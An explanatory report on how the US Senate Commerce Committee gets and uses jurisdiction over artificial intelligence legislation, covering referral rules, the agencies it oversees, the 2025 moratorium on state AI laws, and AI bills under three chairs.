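# The US Senate Commerce Committee's jurisdiction over artificial intelligence

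## The Senate rule behind the committee's authority, and how AI bills reach it

The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, or Senate Commerce Committee, handles much of the Senate's legislation on artificial intelligence. It is a standing committee, a permanent panel that examines and rewrites bills before the full Senate votes on them. It has 28 members, 15 Republicans and 13 Democrats. Its chairman is Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, and its ranking member (the senior minority-party senator on the committee) is Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State.

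After a senator introduces a bill, the Senate normally assigns it to a committee, a step called referral. The committee may hold hearings on the bill and then a markup, a meeting where members can amend the bill and vote on sending it to the full Senate. If the committee does nothing, the bill usually dies. A bill the committee approves still needs the votes of the Senate and the House of Representatives and the president's signature. A committee's jurisdiction is the set of subjects on which it may receive bills and conduct oversight. Jurisdiction over AI therefore determines which senators first get to rewrite an AI bill and which chair can leave it off the agenda.

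Five federal bodies matter for the committee's work on AI:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, advances "measurement science, standards, and technology", in the words of its mission as the House Science Committee (2026) quotes it.
- The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for research and education in science and engineering, mostly at universities.
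- The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), also in the Department of Commerce, advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair and deceptive business practices.
- The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and runs on about $8 million a year.

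### What Rule XXV lists

Senate Rule XXV sets out the subjects that belong to each committee. In the U.S. Senate's *Standing Rules of the Senate*, the list for Commerce has nineteen entries, and most of them concern transport or the sea. The Coast Guard comes first; sports is number sixteen. Artificial intelligence does not appear, and neither do computers, software or the internet. The committee's claim to AI rests on five entries:

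- "Communications" (number 3)
- "Interstate commerce" (6)
- "Regulation of consumer products and services" (13)
- "Science, engineering, and technology research and development and policy" (15)
- "Standards and measurement" (17)

A bill requiring NIST to write testing methods for AI models fits the entry on standards almost exactly. The science entry is wider because it covers policy as well as research, and it includes the work of both NSF and OSTP. The consumer entry covers AI products sold to the public and the FTC's enforcement against the companies that sell them. It has exceptions for credit, financial services and housing, so a bill about AI in mortgage lending would have to reach Commerce under another entry. "Interstate commerce" could describe nearly any product with a national market, but several other committees also deal with national businesses, so this entry is a poor guide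 to where a particular bill will go.

The entries in Rule XXV are subjects rather than agencies. Oleszek (2021), in *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the Senate*, a guide from Congress's nonpartisan research service, stresses this point and notes that more than one committee can often claim part of a broad subject. Rule XXV doesn't assign NIST to Commerce by name. The committee oversees NIST because the agency works on standards and measurement.

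Rule XXV also directs the committee to study all matters relating to science and technology, communications and consumer affairs, and to report on them from time to time. Committee boundaries are looser for this oversight work than for bills. A disputed bill almost always goes to one committee, but two committees can both hold hearings on AI, and Oleszek observes that senators generally have no formal objection they can raise on the floor to settle which committee should hold them.

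### How science came to a commerce committee

The committee is much older than its responsibility for science. The National Archives' *Guide to Senate Records* traces it to the Committee on Commerce and Manufactures, which the Senate created on December 10, 1816. That committee's early work covered tariffs, lighthouses and the care of sick seamen. The Senate split it in two in 1825. In 1946 Congress merged several of its successors and related committees into a Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce, and in 1961 the Senate shortened the name to the Committee on Commerce.

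Before 1946 the Senate's rules did not define what each committee covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Reorganization of the Senate* (2003) quotes Robert La Follette Jr., the Wisconsin senator who led the 1946 reform, on how committees had acquired their subjects. He told the Senate that they did so partly through their names and partly by happening to consider the first bill in a new field. The 1946 law replaced this practice with written lists of each committee's subjects.

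The Commerce Committee gained jurisdiction over science in 1977. That February the Senate passed S. Res. 4, a resolution reorganizing its committees, by 89 votes to 1, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. The resolution abolished the Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences, which had overseen NASA, and moved its duties to a new Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It also moved river and harbor improvements, once most of the Commerce Committee's work, to the Committee on Environment and Public Works.

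The committee's authority over AI comes from the list of subjects in that resolution. The Senate was dividing jurisdiction over the space program and federal research, and it wrote the science entry broadly enough that later senators could fit AI under it without amending the rule. Energy, biomedical and military research are on other committees' lists.

### From introduction to referral

Senators almost always have their bills drafted by the Office of the Legislative Counsel, the Senate's own drafting lawyers, although no rule requires it (Congressional Research Service, 2015). After a senator introduces a bill, it is usually referred to a committee the same day. The presiding officer, the senator in the chair at the time, formally decides which committee receives it. In practice, the parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official who advises on the rules, picks the committee by comparing the text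 with the lists in Rule XXV, ordinarily without any discussion on the floor.

Many bills cover several subjects. Under Rule XVII of the *Standing Rules of the Senate*, a contested bill goes to the committee with jurisdiction over "the subject matter which predominates" in it. Oleszek explains that this is generally the subject that the text treats at greatest length. However, a bill with revenue provisions goes to the Finance Committee even if they fill only a small part of it. An AI bill with a tax credit would therefore probably go to Finance instead of Commerce.

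In Oleszek's example, the Agriculture Committee handles most forestry, while the Energy and Natural Resources Committee handles forests on public land. A bill mainly about private woodland goes to Agriculture, even if some sections cover federal forests. Similarly, Commerce can receive an AI bill with a few sections on copyright, a Judiciary subject, as long as most of the text falls within Commerce's jurisdiction.

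If senators disagree about a referral, the presiding officer decides without debate, and any senator may appeal the decision to the full Senate. The bill can wait at the presiding officer's desk while senators resolve the dispute. Past referrals also serve as precedents for similar bills, and the clearest precedents come from bills on a single narrow subject. A committee that receives the early bills in a new field is therefore well placed to receive later ones, so La Follette's 1946 complaint still partly applies.

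The Senate can refer a bill to two committees, either at once (a joint referral) or one after the other (a sequential referral), but it rarely does. It usually does so by unanimous consent, which any senator can block by objecting. The 1977 reorganization added a second method, a motion that the majority and minority leaders make together. As of June 2021, Oleszek had found no case of the leaders using it.

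Commerce's jurisdiction over NSF, which does a good deal of AI work, is less exclusive than the science entry in Rule XXV suggests. On March 3, 1988, the Senate agreed that bills authorizing certain NSF programs would go first to what is now the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions and then to Commerce. Oleszek presents this sequential arrangement as a standing order, an agreement that covers future bills on the same topic and binds the Senate until the Senate changes it.

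The rules also limit what a committee can add to a bill referred to it. Since 1977, Rule XV has let senators object on the floor to a committee amendment containing significant matter from outside that committee's jurisdiction. Howard Cannon, who chaired the Senate Rules Committee at the time, said the aim was to stop committees from expanding their territory "by fiat". If Commerce amended a bill about NIST standards to rewrite copyright law, for example, a senator could challenge the amendment. But the restriction does not apply when a committee writes and reports a new bill of its own. Oleszek notes that such a bill would probably still sit on the Senate's calendar until the other committees concerned were satisfied.

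### Drafting for a committee, and two bills from one day

Because the subject that takes up the most text generally predominates, a senator drafting an AI bill has some control over which committee receives it. Suppose the senator wants to address chatbots that harm their users. The bill could have NIST develop safety tests and the FTC punish companies that misrepresent the results. Most of its text would then concern standards and consumer products, and it would probably go to Commerce. If the bill instead gave injured users a right to sue, most of its text would concern courts and legal claims, which belong to the Judiciary Committee, and that committee would hold the markup.

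Two AI bills introduced on September 29, 2025, went to different committees. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sponsored the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (S. 2938) with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and the Senate referred it to Commerce. Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, sponsored the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) with Hawley as an original cosponsor, and it went to Judiciary.

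The Risk Evaluation Act would set up a testing program for the most powerful AI systems, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over material such as their code, training data and model weights (the numbers a system learns in training). No one could release such a system without complying, and violations would carry penalties of at least $1 million a day. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, so that people could bring product liability claims against the companies behind them, according to Hawley's office in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. The bill's first title covers the liability of developers and of deployers, the businesses that put a system to use.

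The referral of the Risk Evaluation Act is the less obvious of the two, because the bill places its program in the Department of Energy and assigns no task to NIST or the FTC. The bill is about testing a technology and restricting its sale in interstate commerce, which are Commerce subjects. Nothing in it concerns energy except the department that would run the program, though sorting bills by agency would have sent it to the Energy Committee. The referral supports Oleszek's point about subjects and agencies, and it also shows that drafters have limited control over which committee receives a bill. Writing NIST into a bill helps bring it to Commerce because of what NIST does, and the name alone would probably not be enough.

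The AI LEAD Act could conceivably have gone to Commerce instead of Judiciary. In 2020 the Senate Commerce Committee's *Manufacturing, Trade, and Consumer Protection* page listed product liability among the responsibilities of one of its subcommittees. The most likely reason the bill went to Judiciary is that it is mostly about who can sue whom and what they must prove, and Rule XXV gives civil proceedings to that committee. The referral suited the bill's sponsor, Durbin, who sits on Judiciary. Hawley and Blumenthal, by contrast, do not sit on Commerce, so they cannot vote at any markup of the Risk Evaluation Act.

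### The subcommittees that deal with AI

Commerce has six subcommittees, down from seven in the previous Congress. Cruz and Cantwell rearranged and renamed them in early 2025, but the old names still appear in some guides. The committee's website has listed a hearing on AI and communications networks under "Communications, Media, and Broadband", now called Telecommunications and Media. The names and leaders below come from the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Cantwell Announce Commerce Subcommittee Rosters for 119th Congress*.

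| Subcommittee | Chair | Ranking member | Agencies that matter for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness | Ted Budd (R-N.C.) | Tammy Baldwin (D-Wis.) | NIST, NSF |
| Consumer Protection, Technology, and Data Privacy | Marsha Blackburn (R-Tenn.) | John Hickenlooper (D-Colo.) | FTC |
| Telecommunications and Media | Deb Fischer (R-Neb.) | Ben Ray Luján (D-N.M.) | NTIA |

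Budd's subcommittee was new in 2025. Zhang (2025), in *Congress Fills Out Leadership of Science Committees*, says it oversees NSF and NIST and lists OSTP under the full committee. Fischer's subcommittee oversees NTIA and the Federal Communications Commission (Easterday, 2025, *Fischer to Chair Senate Telecommunications Subcommittee*). In 2020, the subcommittee that handled consumer protection already oversaw the FTC and was responsible for data privacy.

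In practice, these subcommittees hold hearings and leave markups to the full committee. Budd, for example, has chaired a Commerce Committee hearing on the use of AI in the workforce, health care and industry. When the committee took up a batch of bills on June 25, 2025, Cruz convened all its members in what the committee calls an executive session. The committee's list of meetings for 2021 and 2022 shows the same pattern, with subcommittee labels on hearings and none on executive sessions. This is more custom than law, since the Senate's rules let each committee decide what its subcommittees do. A sympathetic subcommittee chair can give an AI bill a hearing and some publicity, but the bill reaches the Senate floor through a meeting that Cruz schedules.

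## What the committee can do to NIST, NSF, NTIA, the FTC and OSTP

The committee can write laws that change what an agency does, vote on the president's nominees to run it, and question its officials. It does not have all of these tools for every agency, and some are much stronger than others.

An authorization is a law that creates an agency or program, sets its duties and may set a ceiling on its spending. Commerce writes authorizations for the agencies that work on its subjects. A different committee writes the appropriation, a separate law that provides the money. If Commerce authorizes $100 million a year for an AI testing center, the appropriators can provide all, some or none of it. At a hearing on February 25, 2025, Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked Michael Kratsios, the nominee to run OSTP, whether he would commit to funding research at the levels Congress had authorized.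 He answered that he would work alongside President Trump, according to *Senate Commerce Committee Moves OSTP Director Nomination to Full Senate* (2025) by FABBS, a federation of scientific societies.

Budget reconciliation, which lets budget measures pass the Senate by simple majority, is an exception. Congress instructs committees to change spending or revenue within their jurisdictions, and Commerce can then provide funding directly in its part of the bill. Cruz did this in 2025 when he tried to limit state AI laws.

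The committee has most of its leverage over a nominee before the confirmation vote. A nominee needs a hearing, and the chair decides when to hold it, so senators can ask for commitments in the meantime. Once the Senate has confirmed someone, the committee cannot remove that person for breaking those commitments.

The committee oversees these agencies mostly through hearings and letters. A letter asking for documents has no legal force, but agencies have reason to answer the committee that writes their laws. The Senate's rules also let every standing committee subpoena witnesses and records. Subpoenas are easier to enforce against companies than against the government. The statute that lets the Senate ask a court to enforce its subpoenas exempts executive officials who refuse on the government's behalf, and a criminal contempt case can proceed only if the Justice Department, which is part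 of the executive branch, agrees to prosecute.

### NIST: voluntary standards and CAISI

NIST does not regulate AI companies. Its best-known work on AI is the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, a guide to finding, measuring and reducing the risks of an AI system. In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress required NIST to write the framework, but companies do not have to follow it.

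NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI models and works with their developers on voluntary standards. The Commerce Department set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. Neither step required a new law, and a later secretary could also change the center's mission or close it without one. The Future of AI Innovation Act, which Cantwell and three colleagues reintroduced in early 2026, would authorize CAISI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

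If Congress wrote CAISI into statute, only another act of Congress could abolish it. The law would set the center's duties, and senators could ask its director why it had neglected one of them. Appropriators would have an authorized program to fund, but they would not have to fund it, and an administration hostile to the center could still leave it short of staff. The standards would remain voluntary unless Congress separately made them binding.

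The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee approved 29 to 0 in June 2026, shows what such a statute might contain. Members added work on standards for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and research on explaining how models reach their outputs. They also directed CAISI to assess trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own. Sponsors withdrew two other amendments, one to raise the center's authorization to $100 million and one to let it hire enough technical experts to do its work. If the House passes the bill, it would probably go to the Senate Commerce Committee.

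### NSF: research money and a shared jurisdiction

NSF funds AI research. In January 2024 it launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power and data they could not otherwise afford. The House Science Committee approved the CREATE AI Act, which would establish the resource in law, at the same June 2026 markup, again by 29 to 0. Other bills from that markup would have NSF pay for AI scholarships, teacher training and fellowships.

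Commerce has less control over NSF than over NIST. The Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) gets the first turn at certain NSF bills under the 1988 standing order. HELP also receives nominations for NSF director, as it did with Sethuraman Panchanathan's in 2020, so Commerce cannot hold up a nominee to obtain promises about AI research.

The committee's members have instead raised NSF with officials from outside the agency. At the February 2025 hearing, Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin asked Kratsios whether it would be wise to cut NSF's budget. He said he could not speak for NSF and would follow the president's view. That September, Baldwin criticized the administration for cutting $800 million in NSF grants, according to Space Foundation's *AI've Got a Plan* (2025). The committee had no direct way to reverse the cuts.

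### The FTC: consumer protection after *Trump v. Slaughter*

The FTC Act's ban on unfair or deceptive practices applies to AI products, although the Act doesn't mention AI. A company that lies about what its chatbot can do breaks the same law as one that lies about a vitamin pill. In September 2025 the commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children. Since May 2026 it has also enforced the Take It Down Act's rule that online platforms remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

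The committee votes on every nominee to the FTC. On March 12, 2025, it approved Mark Meador by 20 votes to 8, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Approves 14 Bills and Advances Two Nominations*. At the time, the law let the president fire a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump removed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, that month on other grounds. Her termination letter described her service as "inconsistent with [the] Administration's priorities", as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*.

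On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the firing was lawful, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported. The decision overturned a 1935 precedent that had protected commissioners at the FTC and similar agencies.

The ruling reduces the influence the committee gains from voting on FTC nominees. If a nominee promises senators to investigate AI companions and the White House later objects, the president can now dismiss the commissioner for keeping that promise, whereas before the ruling the commissioner could investigate and remain in office. Senators of the party out of power probably lose the most, because commissioners from their party could previously dissent in public without risking their jobs. The committee still votes on replacements and can rewrite the FTC's legal powers.

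It is less clear how much will change in practice. The law firm Weil points out that the effect of the decision depends on what future presidents do with it, and that the White House already had significant influence over the FTC's enforcement and rulemaking. Trump used that influence in his executive order of December 11, 2025, six months before the Court ruled. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) gave the FTC's chairman 90 days to issue a policy statement on AI that explains when the FTC Act overrides state laws requiring AI models to alter truthful outputs.

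### OSTP: what a White House office has to answer

OSTP coordinates AI policy across the government but runs few programs of its own, so the committee can influence it mainly through the director's confirmation and later testimony. The director, Michael Kratsios, previously a managing director at the AI company Scale AI, had his confirmation hearing on February 25, 2025. The committee approved him 24 to 4 on March 12, and the Senate confirmed him 74 to 25 on March 25. The hearing produced few commitments. Kratsios called it "common sense" to review agencies for possible cuts, according to Axios (2025). When senators asked him to honor existing agreements under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that funds chip factories, he deferred to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

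Kratsios returned on September 10, 2025, as the only witness when Budd's subcommittee held a hearing on the AI Action Plan, the administration's strategy for AI. Cruz got him to endorse "regulatory sandboxes", programs in which companies test products under relaxed rules. That day Cruz also introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would create such a program at OSTP. Cantwell asked for action on seven AI bills the committee had already approved, which she said matched parts of the plan.

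The plan proposes limiting federal money for states with unduly restrictive AI laws. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, asked who would decide which laws were "prudent". Kratsios said the agencies and cabinet secretaries in charge of each funding program would decide, the Space Foundation reports. Senators learned from his answer which officials to question next, but it gave them no say in the decision.

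The committee can call OSTP's director, Kratsios, to testify because Congress created the office by law and the Senate confirms him. But he is also assistant to the president for science and technology. Administrations of both parties have argued that Congress cannot compel a president's close advisers to testify, and presidents claim executive privilege over the advice they receive. Two federal trial judges have rejected the broad claim that advisers are immune, but such disputes can take years and often end in a compromise. The committee can question Kratsios about a published plan and OSTP's spending, but it would probably struggle to obtain a draft he showed to Trump or an account of their conversations.

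The December 2025 order gave much of the work on AI policy to people in this protected position. It assigned the administration's proposal for a national AI law jointly to Kratsios, as assistant to the president, and the special advisor for AI and crypto. The special advisor's post needs no Senate confirmation, so the committee did not vote on who filled it.

### NTIA and the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws

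NTIA has mainly advised on AI. In 2024, for example, it recommended that the government monitor the risks of AI models with publicly available weights before restricting those models. But it also manages the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 to extend internet service to places without it. NTIA distributes the money through the states, and in 2025 Cruz tried to use the program to stop states from enforcing their AI laws.

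The House had already passed a version in its budget bill that May, barring states and localities from regulating AI for ten years. As an ordinary bill, this preemption of state law by federal law would have needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, where Republicans had 53 seats. Reconciliation needed only a simple majority, but its Byrd rule excludes provisions that do not affect the budget or whose budget effect is, in the words of the Center for American Progress, "merely incidental to their primary policy purpose". A plain ban on state laws spends no money, so it would probably have failed that test.

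Cruz solved the problem by making the ban a condition of a federal grant. His June 5 text, reproduced in TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), added $500 million to BEAD and let states spend BEAD money on AI infrastructure, but cut off funds to any state that enforced a law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI. Inside Privacy reported that the Senate parliamentarian concluded the proposal complied with the Byrd rule. On June 11, Democrats on the committee asked Cruz to hold a markup of the Commerce part of the bill, where they could have offered amendments, but he released the revisions himself.

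| Version | Limit on state AI laws | What a state would lose by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| House bill, May 2025 | Ten-year ban | Nothing, because the ban applied to every state |
| Cruz's first text, June 5 | Ten years, with exceptions for general laws and laws that help AI adoption | BEAD funding |
| Cruz's revision, June 25 | Ten years, renamed a "temporary pause" | A share of the new $500 million, according to Cruz; potentially all its BEAD money, according to Cantwell |
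| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, late June | Five years, with exceptions for children's online safety and people's images and likenesses | The link to broadband money remained |

#### How much money was at risk

Cruz said the condition applied only to states that wanted some of the new money. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* describes an "optional $500 million state AI program". On that reading, a state could turn down the new money and keep both its AI laws and its original grant.

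Cantwell argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the condition applied to all $42.45 billion. Her example was Utah, which requires businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with generative AI. NTIA had committed $317 million to Utah, but the state had not yet committed that money to the companies that would build the networks. Under the revised text, she said, Utah would have to certify that it was complying with the pause before it could commit the money, even if it wanted none of the new $500 million. NTIA could also take back the $317 million and offer it again with the AI condition attached.

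The wording of the June 5 text favored Cantwell's reading. It withheld any "amounts made available to carry out this section" from a state that broke the moratorium, and "this section" was the entire BEAD statute. It also let NTIA reclaim money from such a state. Cruz said the revision did not target existing grants, but Cantwell said it contained much the same mechanism. The provision never became law, so no court had to settle the question, but a governor with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake would have had good reason not to rely on Cruz's reading.

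#### The arguments, and the vote

Supporters of the moratorium argued that AI developers sell nationally and would otherwise have to follow up to 50 sets of rules. Kratsios later told the committee that this "patchwork" favored large technology companies with "armies of lawyers" over smaller competitors, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Budd, Commerce Committee Colleagues Highlight Need to Bolster U.S. leadership*. Cruz added that states could still enforce technology-neutral laws, such as those on consumer protection and intellectual property.

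Opponents replied that the provision removed state protections without replacing them with federal ones. They also said it was too broad. The June 5 text covered "automated decision systems", including any process that used statistical modeling or data analytics to produce a score that materially influenced a person's decision. Cantwell warned that similar wording in the revision could block state oversight of insurance algorithms and utility rates. States have long supervised insurers and utilities, so the broad wording was a serious drafting problem even for someone who wanted a single national rule for chatbots.

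Opposition also came from Cruz's own party. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* counts 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents. According to Axios (2025), some Republican senators thought their states had good AI laws, and some disliked the risk to popular internet grants. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who chairs Commerce's consumer protection subcommittee, negotiated the five-year compromise with Cruz and then abandoned it during the Senate's voting session. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that she was one of four Republicans who had vocally opposed the provision. Four were enough for a majority of 51 when combined with all 47 members of the Democratic caucus.

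Early on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to adopt Blackburn and Cantwell's amendment removing the provision. Cruz voted for the amendment too, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025). The margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption, because once the compromise had collapsed, the provision's supporters were likely to lose anyway and had little reason to go on record supporting it. The rest of the bill passed later that day on Vice President JD Vance's tie-breaking vote.

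#### The December 2025 executive order

Five months later, Trump's order again tied broadband money to state AI laws, this time without new legislation. It gave the commerce secretary 90 days to identify "onerous" state AI laws, and gave NTIA the same 90 days to issue a notice making states with such laws ineligible for BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, the money available for purposes other than building networks. The order does not forbid states to enforce their laws, and it does not affect their construction money. But the non-deployment funds are large, roughly $21 billion according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026), because NTIA had told states to favor the cheapest technology over fiber.

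The legal basis is uncertain. Cruz tried to write the AI condition into the BEAD statute, but the Senate took it out, so the order relies on the existing statute. According to Lawfare, the implicit theory is that NTIA may consider a state's AI policy when it judges whether a proposed use of the money is "in the public interest". A state that lost funds could argue that Congress considered this condition and declined to enact it. The order applies the restriction only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", and a court might decide that the law allows very little restriction.

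NTIA missed the March 11, 2026, deadline for rules on the non-deployment funds. That month, Deb Fischer, who chairs Commerce's telecommunications subcommittee, and two other Republican senators wrote to ask for another round of construction grants. In April, Lutnick told a Senate Appropriations subcommittee that the non-deployment guidance would be ready within two months, according to Community Networks' *Lawmakers Press Trump Admin To Stop Waffling On BEAD 'Non Deployment Funds'* (2026). In June, NTIA's administrator, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee to expect the guidance "this summer".

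NTIA announced the construction round on September 3, six months after Fischer's letter, and left the other uses of the money to later guidance. On September 30, six senators from both parties, including Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire and Susan Collins of Maine, wrote to Lutnick and Roth to demand that guidance (Keith 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). States were still waiting to learn what they could do with the money.

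## How Wicker, Cantwell and Cruz used the chair

A committee chair decides which hearings to hold, which bills to mark up and when. The chair also hires the majority's staff, who draft amendments and negotiate with other offices. Senate rules set some limits. Three members can ask for a special meeting, and if the chair doesn't call one, a majority of the committee can. The minority can claim at least a third of the money for staff. But the chair's party normally has most of the seats, so a bill the chair opposes rarely gets a vote.

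| Chair | Dates | Ranking member |
|---|---|---|
| Roger Wicker (R-Miss.) | January 3, 2019, to February 3, 2021 | Cantwell |
| Maria Cantwell (D-Wash.) | February 3, 2021, to January 3, 2025 | Wicker, then Cruz from 2023 |
| Ted Cruz (R-Texas) | Since January 3, 2025 | Cantwell |

Wicker kept the chair for two weeks after Democrats took control of an evenly divided Senate in January 2021, because the parties had not yet agreed on how to organize the committees. Cruz began working on AI before any of the three chaired the full committee. As a subcommittee chair, he held a hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence" on November 30, 2016.

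### Wicker and the National AI Initiative Act

In May 2019, Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act with senators from both parties. It proposed $2.2 billion over five years for AI research and a national office to coordinate the work, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. In March 2020, the leaders of the House Science Committee introduced a similar but larger bill, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act.

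The House attached its AI bill to the annual defense bill in July 2020, and negotiators from the two chambers kept it in the final version. Trump vetoed the defense bill in December for reasons unrelated to AI. The Senate completed the override on January 1, 2021, by a vote of 81 to 13, and the AI provisions became law with the rest of the bill.

The Act gave new work to three of the agencies that Commerce oversees:

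- NIST had to write the AI Risk Management Framework and support technical standards for AI. The Act authorized about $390 million for this over five years.
- NSF received authorization for about $4.8 billion over the same period, mostly for research and education. It also had to set up a task force with OSTP to plan a shared computing resource for researchers, which later became the National AI Research Resource.
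- OSTP had to open a National AI Initiative Office to coordinate AI research across the government.

Wicker's control of the markup agenda mattered less here than for an ordinary bill, because the Armed Services committees lead negotiations on the defense bill, though he also sat on the Senate Armed Services Committee. The Act still gave Commerce much of its later work on AI, since the committee could now question NIST and OSTP about duties Congress had written into law.

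### Cantwell and the CHIPS and Science Act

Cantwell's first large bill as chair was the Endless Frontier Act, which proposed $100 billion for a new technology directorate at NSF. The committee approved it 24 to 4 on May 12, 2021, after rewriting much of it. The version that passed the Senate that June gave the directorate about $29 billion and set aside about $17 billion for the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories had wanted a share.

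Much of this work ended up in the CHIPS and Science Act, signed on August 9, 2022. The law created the NSF directorate and put AI first on its initial list of technologies to support. It authorized $81 billion for NSF over five years, but appropriators provided far less. For 2024, the law authorized about $15.6 billion, and NSF received about $9 billion.

### The markup of July 31, 2024

By 2024, senators had introduced dozens of AI bills, and Cantwell put a large group of them on the agenda for a single markup. The committee approved bills on research, education, testing and deepfakes, including these:

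| Bill | Lead sponsors | What it would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Cantwell, Todd Young (R-Ind.) | Authorize the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI |
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act | John Thune (R-S.D.), Klobuchar | Require companies to assess the risks of AI used in important decisions |
| VET AI Act | Hickenlooper, Shelley Moore Capito (R-W.Va.) | Have NIST write guidelines for outside evaluators of AI systems |
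| CREATE AI Act | Heinrich, Young | Establish the National AI Research Resource in law |
| NSF AI Education Act | Cantwell, Jerry Moran (R-Kan.) | Expand education in AI and quantum technology |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Cruz, Klobuchar | Criminalize publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones |

Wicker was one of the sponsors of the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have authorized the institute. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*, the bill would also have created programs with the national laboratories to test the most complex AI models, offered prizes for solving technical problems, and directed science agencies to publish datasets for AI developers. More than 45 technology companies, advocacy groups and other organizations had urged the committee to pass it that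 week.

Cruz, then the ranking member, opened the meeting by warning that large technology companies and the left were trying to hand control of AI to federal agencies. He argued that this would hurt entrepreneurs and that any legislation should be "targeted", according to the Senate Commerce Committee. His own TAKE IT DOWN Act is targeted in that it deals with one kind of harmful conduct. The Future of AI Innovation Act gave the institute no power to regulate anyone, so Cruz's warning applied less to the bill's text than to what agencies might later do with the institute's standards.

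The committee added a Cruz amendment to that bill before approving it. The amendment would have required the president to stop agencies from promoting certain ideas about AI, including the idea that designers should prevent systems from having unequal effects on protected groups. This probably made the bill harder to pass on the floor, since many Democrats support the policies the amendment would have banned.

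None of the bills became law before that Congress ended on January 3, 2025. The TAKE IT DOWN Act came closest, passing the Senate in December 2024, but the House did not take it up. Axios (2024) reported that Republicans, who had won the Senate in November, had little incentive to compromise on the others when they could wait two months and write their own bills. Only 24 legislative days remained, which left no time for long debates, so most of the bills would have needed unanimous consent.

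The TAKE IT DOWN Act expired when the previous Congress ended without enacting it. Cruz reintroduced it in January 2025, and Trump signed it on May 19. It was the only enacted law among the AI bills selected for the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), as of its June update.

The Future of AI Innovation Act returned in early 2026 as S. 3952. Young, whose party now had the majority, became its lead sponsor, with Cantwell as a cosponsor. The bill had not become law by early December 2026, and it will expire on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

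### Cruz's framework and the SANDBOX Act

After the Senate removed his moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, Cruz released a broader plan on September 10. The Senate Commerce Committee called it a "light-touch regulatory strategy". Its five pillars cover economic growth, free speech, the patchwork of state laws, harmful uses of AI, and human dignity, which includes opposition to using AI for eugenics.

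The SANDBOX Act, introduced the same day, was the first bill under the plan. It would let companies ask for temporary relief from federal regulations that get in the way of an AI product. Suppose a trucking company wants an AI camera system to carry out brake inspections that federal rules reserve for qualified inspectors. It would go through these steps:

1. The company applies to OSTP and names the rules it wants the government to waive or change. It explains how a waiver would help customers, make the business more efficient, create jobs or advance AI. It also lists the foreseeable risks and explains why the benefits outweigh them.
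2. OSTP sends the application to the agency responsible for the rule, in this case the Department of Transportation.
3. The agency has 90 days to decide, with a possible extension. If it misses the deadline, the bill treats its silence as approval.
4. If the agency refuses, the company can appeal to OSTP's director, who can overrule the agency.
5. A waiver lasts two years, and the company can renew it up to four times, for a total of ten years. It has to report any harm that the product causes.
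6. OSTP tells Congress each year which of the waived rules it should consider changing permanently.

The third and fourth steps are the most important. Agencies can already grant exemptions from many of their rules, but they can also refuse or take years to answer. Under the bill, an agency that answered too slowly would lose its say in the decision, and the director of OSTP, a White House office, could reverse a refusal by the agency with the relevant safety experts. The committee might also struggle to find out why the director had overruled an agency.

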